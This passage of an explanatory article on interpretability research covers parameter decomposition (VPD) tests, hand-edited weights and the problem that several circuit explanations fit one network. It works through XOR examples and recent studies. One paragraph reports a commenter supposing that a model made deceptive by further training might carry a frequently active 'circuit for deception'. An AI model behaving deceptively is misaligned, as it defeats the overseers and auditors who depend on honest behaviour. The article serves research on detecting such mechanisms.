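To compare how interpretable the parts are, the researchers gave a language model several inputs that activate a part and one that does not, and asked it to find the odd one out. VPD subcomponents did about as well as ordinary transcoder features when the researchers ignored importances below 0.1, and better than features from transcoders trained on the final predictions.

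### Splitting and repeatability

When researchers give transcoders and SAEs a larger dictionary, these tools often divide a broad feature into narrower ones. This is called feature splitting, and it means that the number of parts depends partly on the tool. VPD should resist feature splitting for the same reason that it excludes the three copies of the fur detector.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by training VPD with half, one, two and four times the original number of subcomponents. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of transcoder features in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. The paper does not explain why the VPD counts are lower than the 9,972 it reports for the main decomposition. An earlier SPD experiment had shown something like splitting, but the researchers traced it to a mathematical error that allowed negative importances.

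A second test is less convincing. It counts the features that have more than one close match in a larger decomposition. In a per-layer transcoder with about 4,000 features, 57.0 per cent had more than one close match in a version with about 32,000. Between the smallest and largest VPD runs, the figure was 2.7 per cent. But VPD subcomponents from different runs generally resemble each other less than transcoder features do, so many may have had no close match. The steady number of subcomponents is better evidence, though it shows only that VPD finds a similar number each time.

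The researchers repeated the training from different random starts to see whether VPD finds the same subcomponents each time. They matched each subcomponent with its most similar counterpart in another run and averaged the cosine similarities of the pairs.

| What they compared | Average best similarity |
|---|---|
| VPD, directions read | 0.52 |
| VPD, directions written | 0.48 |
| VPD, whole subcomponents | 0.28 |
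| Untrained VPD, directions read or written | 0.13 |
| Untrained VPD, whole subcomponents | 0.01 |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained on activations | 0.81 |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained on final predictions | 0.44 |

Whole subcomponents score lower partly because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their two directions. If both directions matched at 0.5, the subcomponents would match at only 0.25. Even so, the runs agree only moderately, and ordinary transcoders were much more consistent. SAEs also vary between runs, but VPD has the more ambitious aim of finding the mechanisms the network itself uses. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have a range of equally good decompositions, and they value faithfulness above consistency.

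### Editing the weights by hand

If researchers have correctly described what a subcomponent does, they should be able to edit it and predict the result. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, such as ":o". They chose one of six subcomponents that respond to the first character of an emoticon and rarely to the same character elsewhere, because changing what follows every colon would have disrupted its other uses. They kept the direction the subcomponent reads and replaced the direction it writes with one that makes "o" more likely.

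The edit worked without any training examples. The researchers compared it with LoRA, a common method that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. LoRA with 10 examples changed nearby text less than the hand edit did, but changed the model's other predictions more. With 947 examples, LoRA was better on both measures.

The edit is a real test because its result could have contradicted the description, but it covers only half of the subcomponent. It supports the claim about what the subcomponent detects, but doesn't test what the subcomponent originally wrote, because the researchers replaced that part. They also measured success only where the subcomponent was active, so any emoticon it missed did not count as a failure. They acknowledge that they picked a favourable example, in which a few subcomponents seemed to deal only with emoticons.

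*Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project, used the same decomposition to train selected subcomponents while leaving the rest of the model fixed. Performance improved as soon as the author switched to a single subcomponent whose description mentioned only German. The author presents this as a sanity check on the decomposition. For stronger evidence, researchers could repeat such edits on many subcomponents, write down the expected effects beforehand, and include randomly chosen subcomponents as a control.

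### How much robustness to demand

The third requirement says that unneeded components should be removable in any combination, but Bushnaq and colleagues do not require a decomposition to survive every possible attack, because of superposition. Suppose a model contains 10,000 circuits that a given input does not use, and overlap makes half of them add 0.001 to a score and half subtract 0.001. These effects cancel, but an adversary that removed only the circuits that subtract would raise the score by 5. A strict test would then count all 10,000 circuits as important on that input, and the explanation would be useless.

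They deal with this by making the adversary use the same setting of *r* for a subcomponent across a whole batch of text during evaluation. Noise differs from one passage to another, so a setting that exploits it in one passage should do little in the rest, while a real flaw in the decomposition should appear in many passages. They also suggest, as a practical standard, requiring robustness to the removals that people are likely to make. For instance, an engineer who deletes subcomponents to erase knowledge of biology is unlikely to choose the exact combination that disrupts an unrelated sentence.

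This answer does not fully explain the failure after 160 steps, because that search already had to use the same settings for all 128 passages. But it could adjust tens of thousands of values, so it may still have exploited peculiarities of those passages. Researchers could check by applying the same masks to new text. If the damage persisted, the decomposition would have a systematic flaw. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that much greater robustness is possible.

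The standard a decomposition must meet in practice also depends on who uses it. Someone who makes one change to a model can test that change, but an auditor who wants to conclude that the model lacks some ability must rely on the unneeded components being harmless even in combinations that nobody has tried.

When Bushnaq and colleagues announced VPD, one commenter questioned the requirement that each input should need few components, because the most important circuits are probably useful on many tokens. For example, a circuit for deception might be rarely active during a model's original training but active much of the time after further training, if the model had become deceptive.

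One of the researchers replied that VPD can find parts that are nearly always in use. In the second layer, it found a pair of subcomponents that direct attention to recent tokens and are important at 96.7 and 99.8 per cent of positions. Removing one of the pair sharply reduced this attention across several heads, while removing any other subcomponent of the same matrix had no distinguishable effect. The researcher conceded that VPD would struggle to separate several circuits in one layer if all of them were active on every token. In theory it should separate circuits that are very common but not always active, but nobody knows whether it can in practice.

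A network's mechanisms also may not sum to its weights. For example, a matrix might multiply the values of two units by 5, where the units store three features (fur, wheels and leaves) in overlapping directions. If each feature gets its own component, which reads the feature and writes it back five times as strong, the three components sum to a matrix that multiplies by 7.5, because the directions overlap. Scaling the components down so that they sum to the original matrix would leave each one too weak to multiply its feature by 5 on its own.

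VPD would treat this matrix as one component, as SPD did with the matrix that passed its inputs on unchanged. That is sensible here, because no change to the weights could remove the effect on fur without also affecting the other two features. But in a larger network, many mechanisms may be entangled in this way. If so, a decomposition that meets all four requirements would contain some large components that this method could not divide further, and researchers would need another way to describe what happens inside them.

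## When several decompositions pass the same tests

The tests described so far judge one explanation at a time, but two explanations that contradict each other may both pass. An explanation is *identifiable*, a term from statistics, if it is the only one that satisfies the stated criteria. For example, if a receipt shows only that two items cost £10 together, many pairs of prices fit, and checking the addition again won't reveal which pair is right.

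A faithfulness score is wrong if it is higher for the worse of two circuits. Non-identifiability is a separate problem, in which two circuits may both correctly receive a perfect score.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied this problem in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They call two explanations incompatible if both address the same behaviour at the same level of detail but propose different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. A coarse explanation and a detailed one therefore don't count as incompatible.

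### Two circuits for one function

Consider a network that decides whether exactly one of two inputs, *x* and *y*, is on. This function is known as exclusive or, or XOR. The network has four units, each of which outputs zero if its total is negative:

- *h*₁ = *x* + *y*
- *h*₂ = *x* + *y* − 1
- *h*₃ = *x* − *y*
- *h*₄ = *y* − *x*

The score is *h*₁ − 2*h*₂ + *h*₃ + *h*₄, and the network answers "yes" if it is above 0.5.

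| *x*, *y* | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *h*₃ | *h*₄ | Full score | *h*₁ and *h*₂ alone | *h*₃ and *h*₄ alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Either pair of units gives the right answer for every input when the other pair is set to zero. The two circuits share no units and use different algorithms. The first checks that at least one input is on but not both, and the second checks for *x* without *y*, or *y* without *x*.

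Adding units to a working circuit can produce more working circuits. Of the 15 possible groups of units, six answer every input correctly, but only the two pairs contain no unnecessary units. A large count of perfect circuits may therefore include many that are the same few circuits with extra units added.

### Counting every explanation

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, and tested the two main strategies for explaining a network. The first strategy is to find a circuit and then interpret it, so they ran every possible circuit on its own, kept those that made no errors, and looked for a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted each unit's activations. The second strategy is to start with an algorithm and look for neurons whose activations behave like its intermediate steps.

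| What they counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Circuits with zero error | 85 |
| Interpretations per circuit, on average | 535.8 |
| Candidate algorithms that aligned perfectly | 2 of 2 |
| Perfect placements of those algorithms in the network | 159 |

In a second XOR network, one of the 59 perfect circuits has 24 interpretations. One unit in that circuit has three levels of activation: lowest when both inputs are on, higher when neither is, and highest when exactly one is. The unit detects "not both" if the boundary between 0 and 1 falls between the lowest two levels, and "exactly one" if it falls between the highest two. In one interpretation, the output unit passes on the value of this three-level unit, while in another it reverses the value of a different unit. Some other interpretations assign gates that differ only for a combination of values that never occurs.

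Four of the 56 formulas for XOR aligned perfectly with this second network, but these algorithms are closely related. Two of them, "not both, and at least one" and "not (both or neither)", are the same formula with some labels reversed, and they use the same neurons. The other two add a redundant step and are also reversed versions of each other. The algorithm's location in the network is more clearly ambiguous, because either of two first-layer neurons could represent "at least one".

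Méloux and colleagues repeated the search in networks with two to five units per hidden layer. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one circuit with one interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one perfect placement of an algorithm. Training a network to compute several gates at once lowered the number of explanations, but the decline was not significant beyond four gates. Real networks perform many tasks, so they may have fewer explanations per task than these experiments suggest.

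The researchers also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last layers. This is weak evidence about large networks because those layers were again just three units wide.

### Aligning an algorithm with a network

The second strategy relies on *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), which measures how well a network's internal steps match those of an algorithm:

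1. Run the algorithm on one input (the source) and record one of its intermediate values.
2. Run it on another input (the base), but replace that intermediate value with the recorded one.
3. Do the same in the network, copying the activations of the neurons matched to that value.
4. Repeat for every pair of inputs. The IIA is the share of pairs for which the algorithm and the network give the same answer.

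In the four-unit network, suppose *h*₁ represents "at least one input is on" in the first circuit's algorithm. When the base is (1, 0) and the source is (0, 0), the intervention changes this value in the algorithm from true to false, so the algorithm answers "no". In the network, *h*₁ becomes 0, but *h*₃ is still 1, so the network answers "yes". The algorithm and the network agree on 14 of the 16 pairs, an IIA of 0.875. Without *h*₃ and *h*₄, they agree on all 16.

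IIA can therefore expose a circuit that is sufficient but incomplete. It can also separate interpretations that agree on every ordinary input. In the circuit where *h*₁ indicates whether at least one input is on and *h*₂ indicates whether both are, the output could be "*h*₁ is true and *h*₂ is false" or "exactly one of *h*₁ and *h*₂ is true". These interpretations differ only when *h*₁ is false and *h*₂ is true. Copying activations from the run on one input into the run on another can create this state, and the network then outputs "no", as the first interpretation predicts.

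The test becomes much weaker if researchers can choose freely how to read the activations. An alignment map converts a layer's activations into new variables and back, so a value can be spread over several neurons. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that unrestricted maps can perfectly align any network with any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions, such as that different inputs produce different activations.

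The four-unit network meets that assumption, since each input produces a different pattern. A flexible enough map could assign each pattern whatever values an algorithm requires. After an intervention, it could convert the new values back into a pattern that produces the algorithm's answer, so the map itself would be carrying out the algorithm.

Sutter and colleagues also showed this in practice. With non-linear maps, they reached an IIA of 100 per cent on the Mary and John task in language models with random weights, even though these models cannot do the task. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match. The complexity of the map may therefore be informative even when the IIA is not.

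Most researchers avoid the problem by allowing only linear maps, such as rotations of the activation space. *Causal abstraction*, the theory behind IIA, does not require linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody has found an algorithm's variable encoded non-linearly in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks contain non-linear encodings. Linearity is a reasonable working assumption, but the strength of a perfect IIA as evidence depends on how tightly the map is restricted.

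### Circuits that change with the input sample

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can run a discovery method repeatedly and compare the results. Makou, Niu and colleagues did this with a copying task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026). The prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five again, and the model must predict the target. The rule is the same for common and rare words.

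The researchers sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the training data and added a mixed control sample. For each of these five conditions, they ran ACDC on three separate samples in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. The overlap in the table is the number of connections that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

| Parameters in model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Benefit to other bands, as a share of benefit to own band |
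|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 79.5% | 76.3% | 81.4% |
| 160 million | 58.9% | 55.7% | 92.6% |
| 410 million | 44.6% | 43.0% | 96.4% |
| 1 billion | 47.8% | 46.5% | 94.4% |
| 1.4 billion | 38.5% | 36.6% | 97.0% |

Changing the frequency band altered the circuits only slightly more than drawing a new sample from the same band. In the largest model, only 21 to 27 per cent of the connections recurred in all three samples from a band. But a circuit from one sample worked about as well on another sample from the same band.

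The last column shows whether connections found for only one word-frequency band help that band more than the others. Makou and colleagues started with the connections common to all five conditions and added those found for a single band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that band and 73.3 points on the others, so connections that seemed specific to rare words, for example, helped almost as much with common words. Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by 1 point.

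The circuits also shared much of their function. In the four larger models, keeping only the connections common to all five conditions reduced accuracy, but adding those that appeared in three or four conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the loss. In the largest model, the connections common to all five achieved only 14 per cent of the full circuits' accuracy.

Even the strict set did much better when the researchers tested it more coarsely, keeping every outgoing connection from each of its components. Its accuracy in the largest model rose by 85 points. This fits Li and Subramani's finding that whole components recur across prompts more reliably than individual neurons. But the coarser test is easier because it restores connections that ACDC had discarded, so Makou and colleagues recommend treating its result as an upper bound.

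They also tested the intact models by copying activations between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied activations at least 94 per cent of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two prompts came from the same band. This is the best evidence that the models handle rare and common words in the same way, because it does not depend on the discovered circuits.

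A positive control showed that the method can detect real differences. The researchers trained small transformers to copy an answer from the prompt or recall it from a memorised table, depending on the first token. Six models used separate components for the two rules, and in these models, connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

However, the copying circuits were not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92.1 per cent accurate on the two more common bands, but circuits from the more common bands were only 71.7 per cent accurate on the rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. It mostly reversed in a second task on grammar. They say they cannot tell from their results whether the model has several independent pathways or the discovery method merely selects different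 pieces of one.

### Searching for circuits with little in common

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) deliberately looked for different circuits for the task about Mary and John. They trained a mask over GPT-2's connections, then trained another with a penalty for reusing connections from the first. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared 96, compared with about 46 expected by chance. Both always scored the right name above the wrong one.

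Chen and colleagues conclude that a model's ability does not belong to one privileged mechanism, but their circuits have more in common than this suggests. Only 11 connections appeared in all 20 circuits, but those 11 alone were over 90 per cent accurate. Three of the 11 were 86.7 per cent accurate on their own, and when the researchers excluded those three, the search could no longer find a circuit above 80 per cent.

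It could do so again once they split the task by the order of the names. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that a model may process examples of one task in different ways, and finds that a circuit for one variant of a task can have low faithfulness on another. Some apparent non-uniqueness may therefore come from treating several tasks as one. Learned masks can also create functions, so two successful masks do not prove that the intact model uses both circuits.

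In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested models on questions that required two steps, such as naming the villain who opposes the main character of *The Lion King*. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and tested all 4,096 subsets by replacing their activations with those from a question about the first step alone, leaving the rest of the model intact. This could change the model's preferred answer from "Scar" to "Simba".

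Copying all 12 neurons changed the preferred answer in 28 cases across three models. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it. Such pairs were more common when the model had been less confident, though Yavuz chose the confidence cut-off after seeing some of the results. A small change may be enough to alter an uncertain answer, so this test shows that different subsets of neurons can change the answer, but not that each subset normally produces it.

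Analysts' choices can affect the result even more than the input sample does. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, searched for circuits in GPT-2 small under 15,840 combinations of published settings, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4 per cent of their connections. The most common description placed the behaviour mainly in early layers, while the next most common placed it in late layers.

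Unlike the copying circuits, these did not seem to share a function. Any two circuits succeeded and failed on the same prompts hardly more often than chance would predict from their overall accuracy. But about a third of the circuits had only ten connections, and accuracy at the low end of the range was 51 per cent, where guessing gives 50. Many would have failed a test of sufficiency, so they are poor examples of rival explanations that pass the same tests. The study is better evidence that an auditor should not rely on one analyst's settings. Mahale suggests reporting the share of defensible settings that lead to the same claim. For the most common claim, that share was 41 per cent.

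### Comparing explanations by their implementations

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, respond to non-uniqueness by asking whether two interpretations are equivalent instead of which one is correct. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements either one also implements the other. By this definition, "not both, and at least one" is equivalent to "not (both or neither)". The algorithms of the two pairs in the four-unit network are not equivalent, because a network with only *h*₁ and *h*₂ implements the first algorithm but has no units for the intermediate steps of the second.

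The answer depends on the level of detail. If an interpretation describes only the inputs and outputs, all networks that compute XOR are equivalent.

Researchers cannot list every possible implementation, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence between two models from a sample. They create variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave its interpretation unchanged. They then check whether a model's activations are closer to its own variant's or to the other model's, allowing for linear transformations. If the interpretations are equivalent, the other model's activations should be closer about half the time.

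Each round makes one comparison in each direction. If *s* is the number of times a model is closer to its own variant in *n* rounds, the score, called congruity, is:

congruity = 1 − |*s* ÷ *n* − 1|

In 100 rounds there are 200 comparisons. Congruity is 1 if a model is closer to its own variant in 100 of them, 0.8 if it is closer in 120, and 0 if it is closer in all 200.

The researchers calibrated the method on networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They built 100 networks for each of six known algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. The score therefore also reflected how similar two algorithms were.

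On the task about Mary and John, average congruity was 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but only 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. The result is less convincing evidence than the calibration, because models in one family also share their training data and general design, which alone could make their activations similar. The method also needs a circuit to determine which components it can safely alter, so if several circuits are possible, the choice of circuit could affect the result.

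### Whether non-uniqueness matters

Chen et al. and Makou et al. both conclude that researchers should not present one discovered circuit as *the* mechanism. The four-unit network supports this conclusion, because someone who found only *h*₁ and *h*₂ would be right that this pair can compute XOR but wrong to think the network relies on it alone. The network still has a definite mechanism. It adds the results of both pairs, so a complete account would include all four units.

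A more pragmatic view, which Méloux and colleagues discuss, is that several explanations are harmless if they are equally useful for predicting and controlling the network. They compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. The two formulas with reversed labels are harmless in this way. The two XOR circuits are not, because they disagree about what happens when a unit is removed:

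| Unit removed | Input | Prediction from *h*₁ and *h*₂ | Prediction from *h*₃ and *h*₄ | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *h*₁ | 1, 0 | No | Yes | Yes |
| *h*₂ | 1, 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| *h*₃ | 1, 0 | Yes | No | Yes |

Each circuit makes at least one wrong prediction, although both are perfect on ordinary inputs. An engineer who removed *h*₁ to stop the network from recognising (1, 0) would fail. So agreement on outputs does not show that non-uniqueness is harmless. Researchers would need to compare the explanations' predictions for the interventions they intend to make.

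Other researchers hope that stricter criteria will leave only one explanation. Choosing the smallest circuit does not help here, because both circuits have two units. Méloux and colleagues also found that selecting for sparsity still left more than one explanation in their networks, and they question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject another explanation.

Requiring that the other units be removable in any combination distinguishes the two pairs. The first pair passes because removing *h*₃, *h*₄ or both never changes the network's answer. The second fails because removing *h*₂ alone makes the network answer "yes" to (1, 1). But the surviving explanation still wrongly predicts the effect of removing *h*₁, so a criterion can select a unique explanation that is incomplete.

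The completeness test that Wang and colleagues used rejects both pairs, because removing *h*₁ or *h*₃ affects a pair and the full network differently. Requiring the exact score on every input also rejects them, and leaves only the circuit with all four units. That circuit is the whole network, so the search has not simplified anything.

In larger networks, several decompositions may still meet a stricter criterion. VPD trains components so that the unneeded ones can be removed in any combination, but repeated runs produced decompositions that agreed only moderately. The components did not fully meet that requirement, so it remains unclear whether a decomposition that fully met it would be unique.
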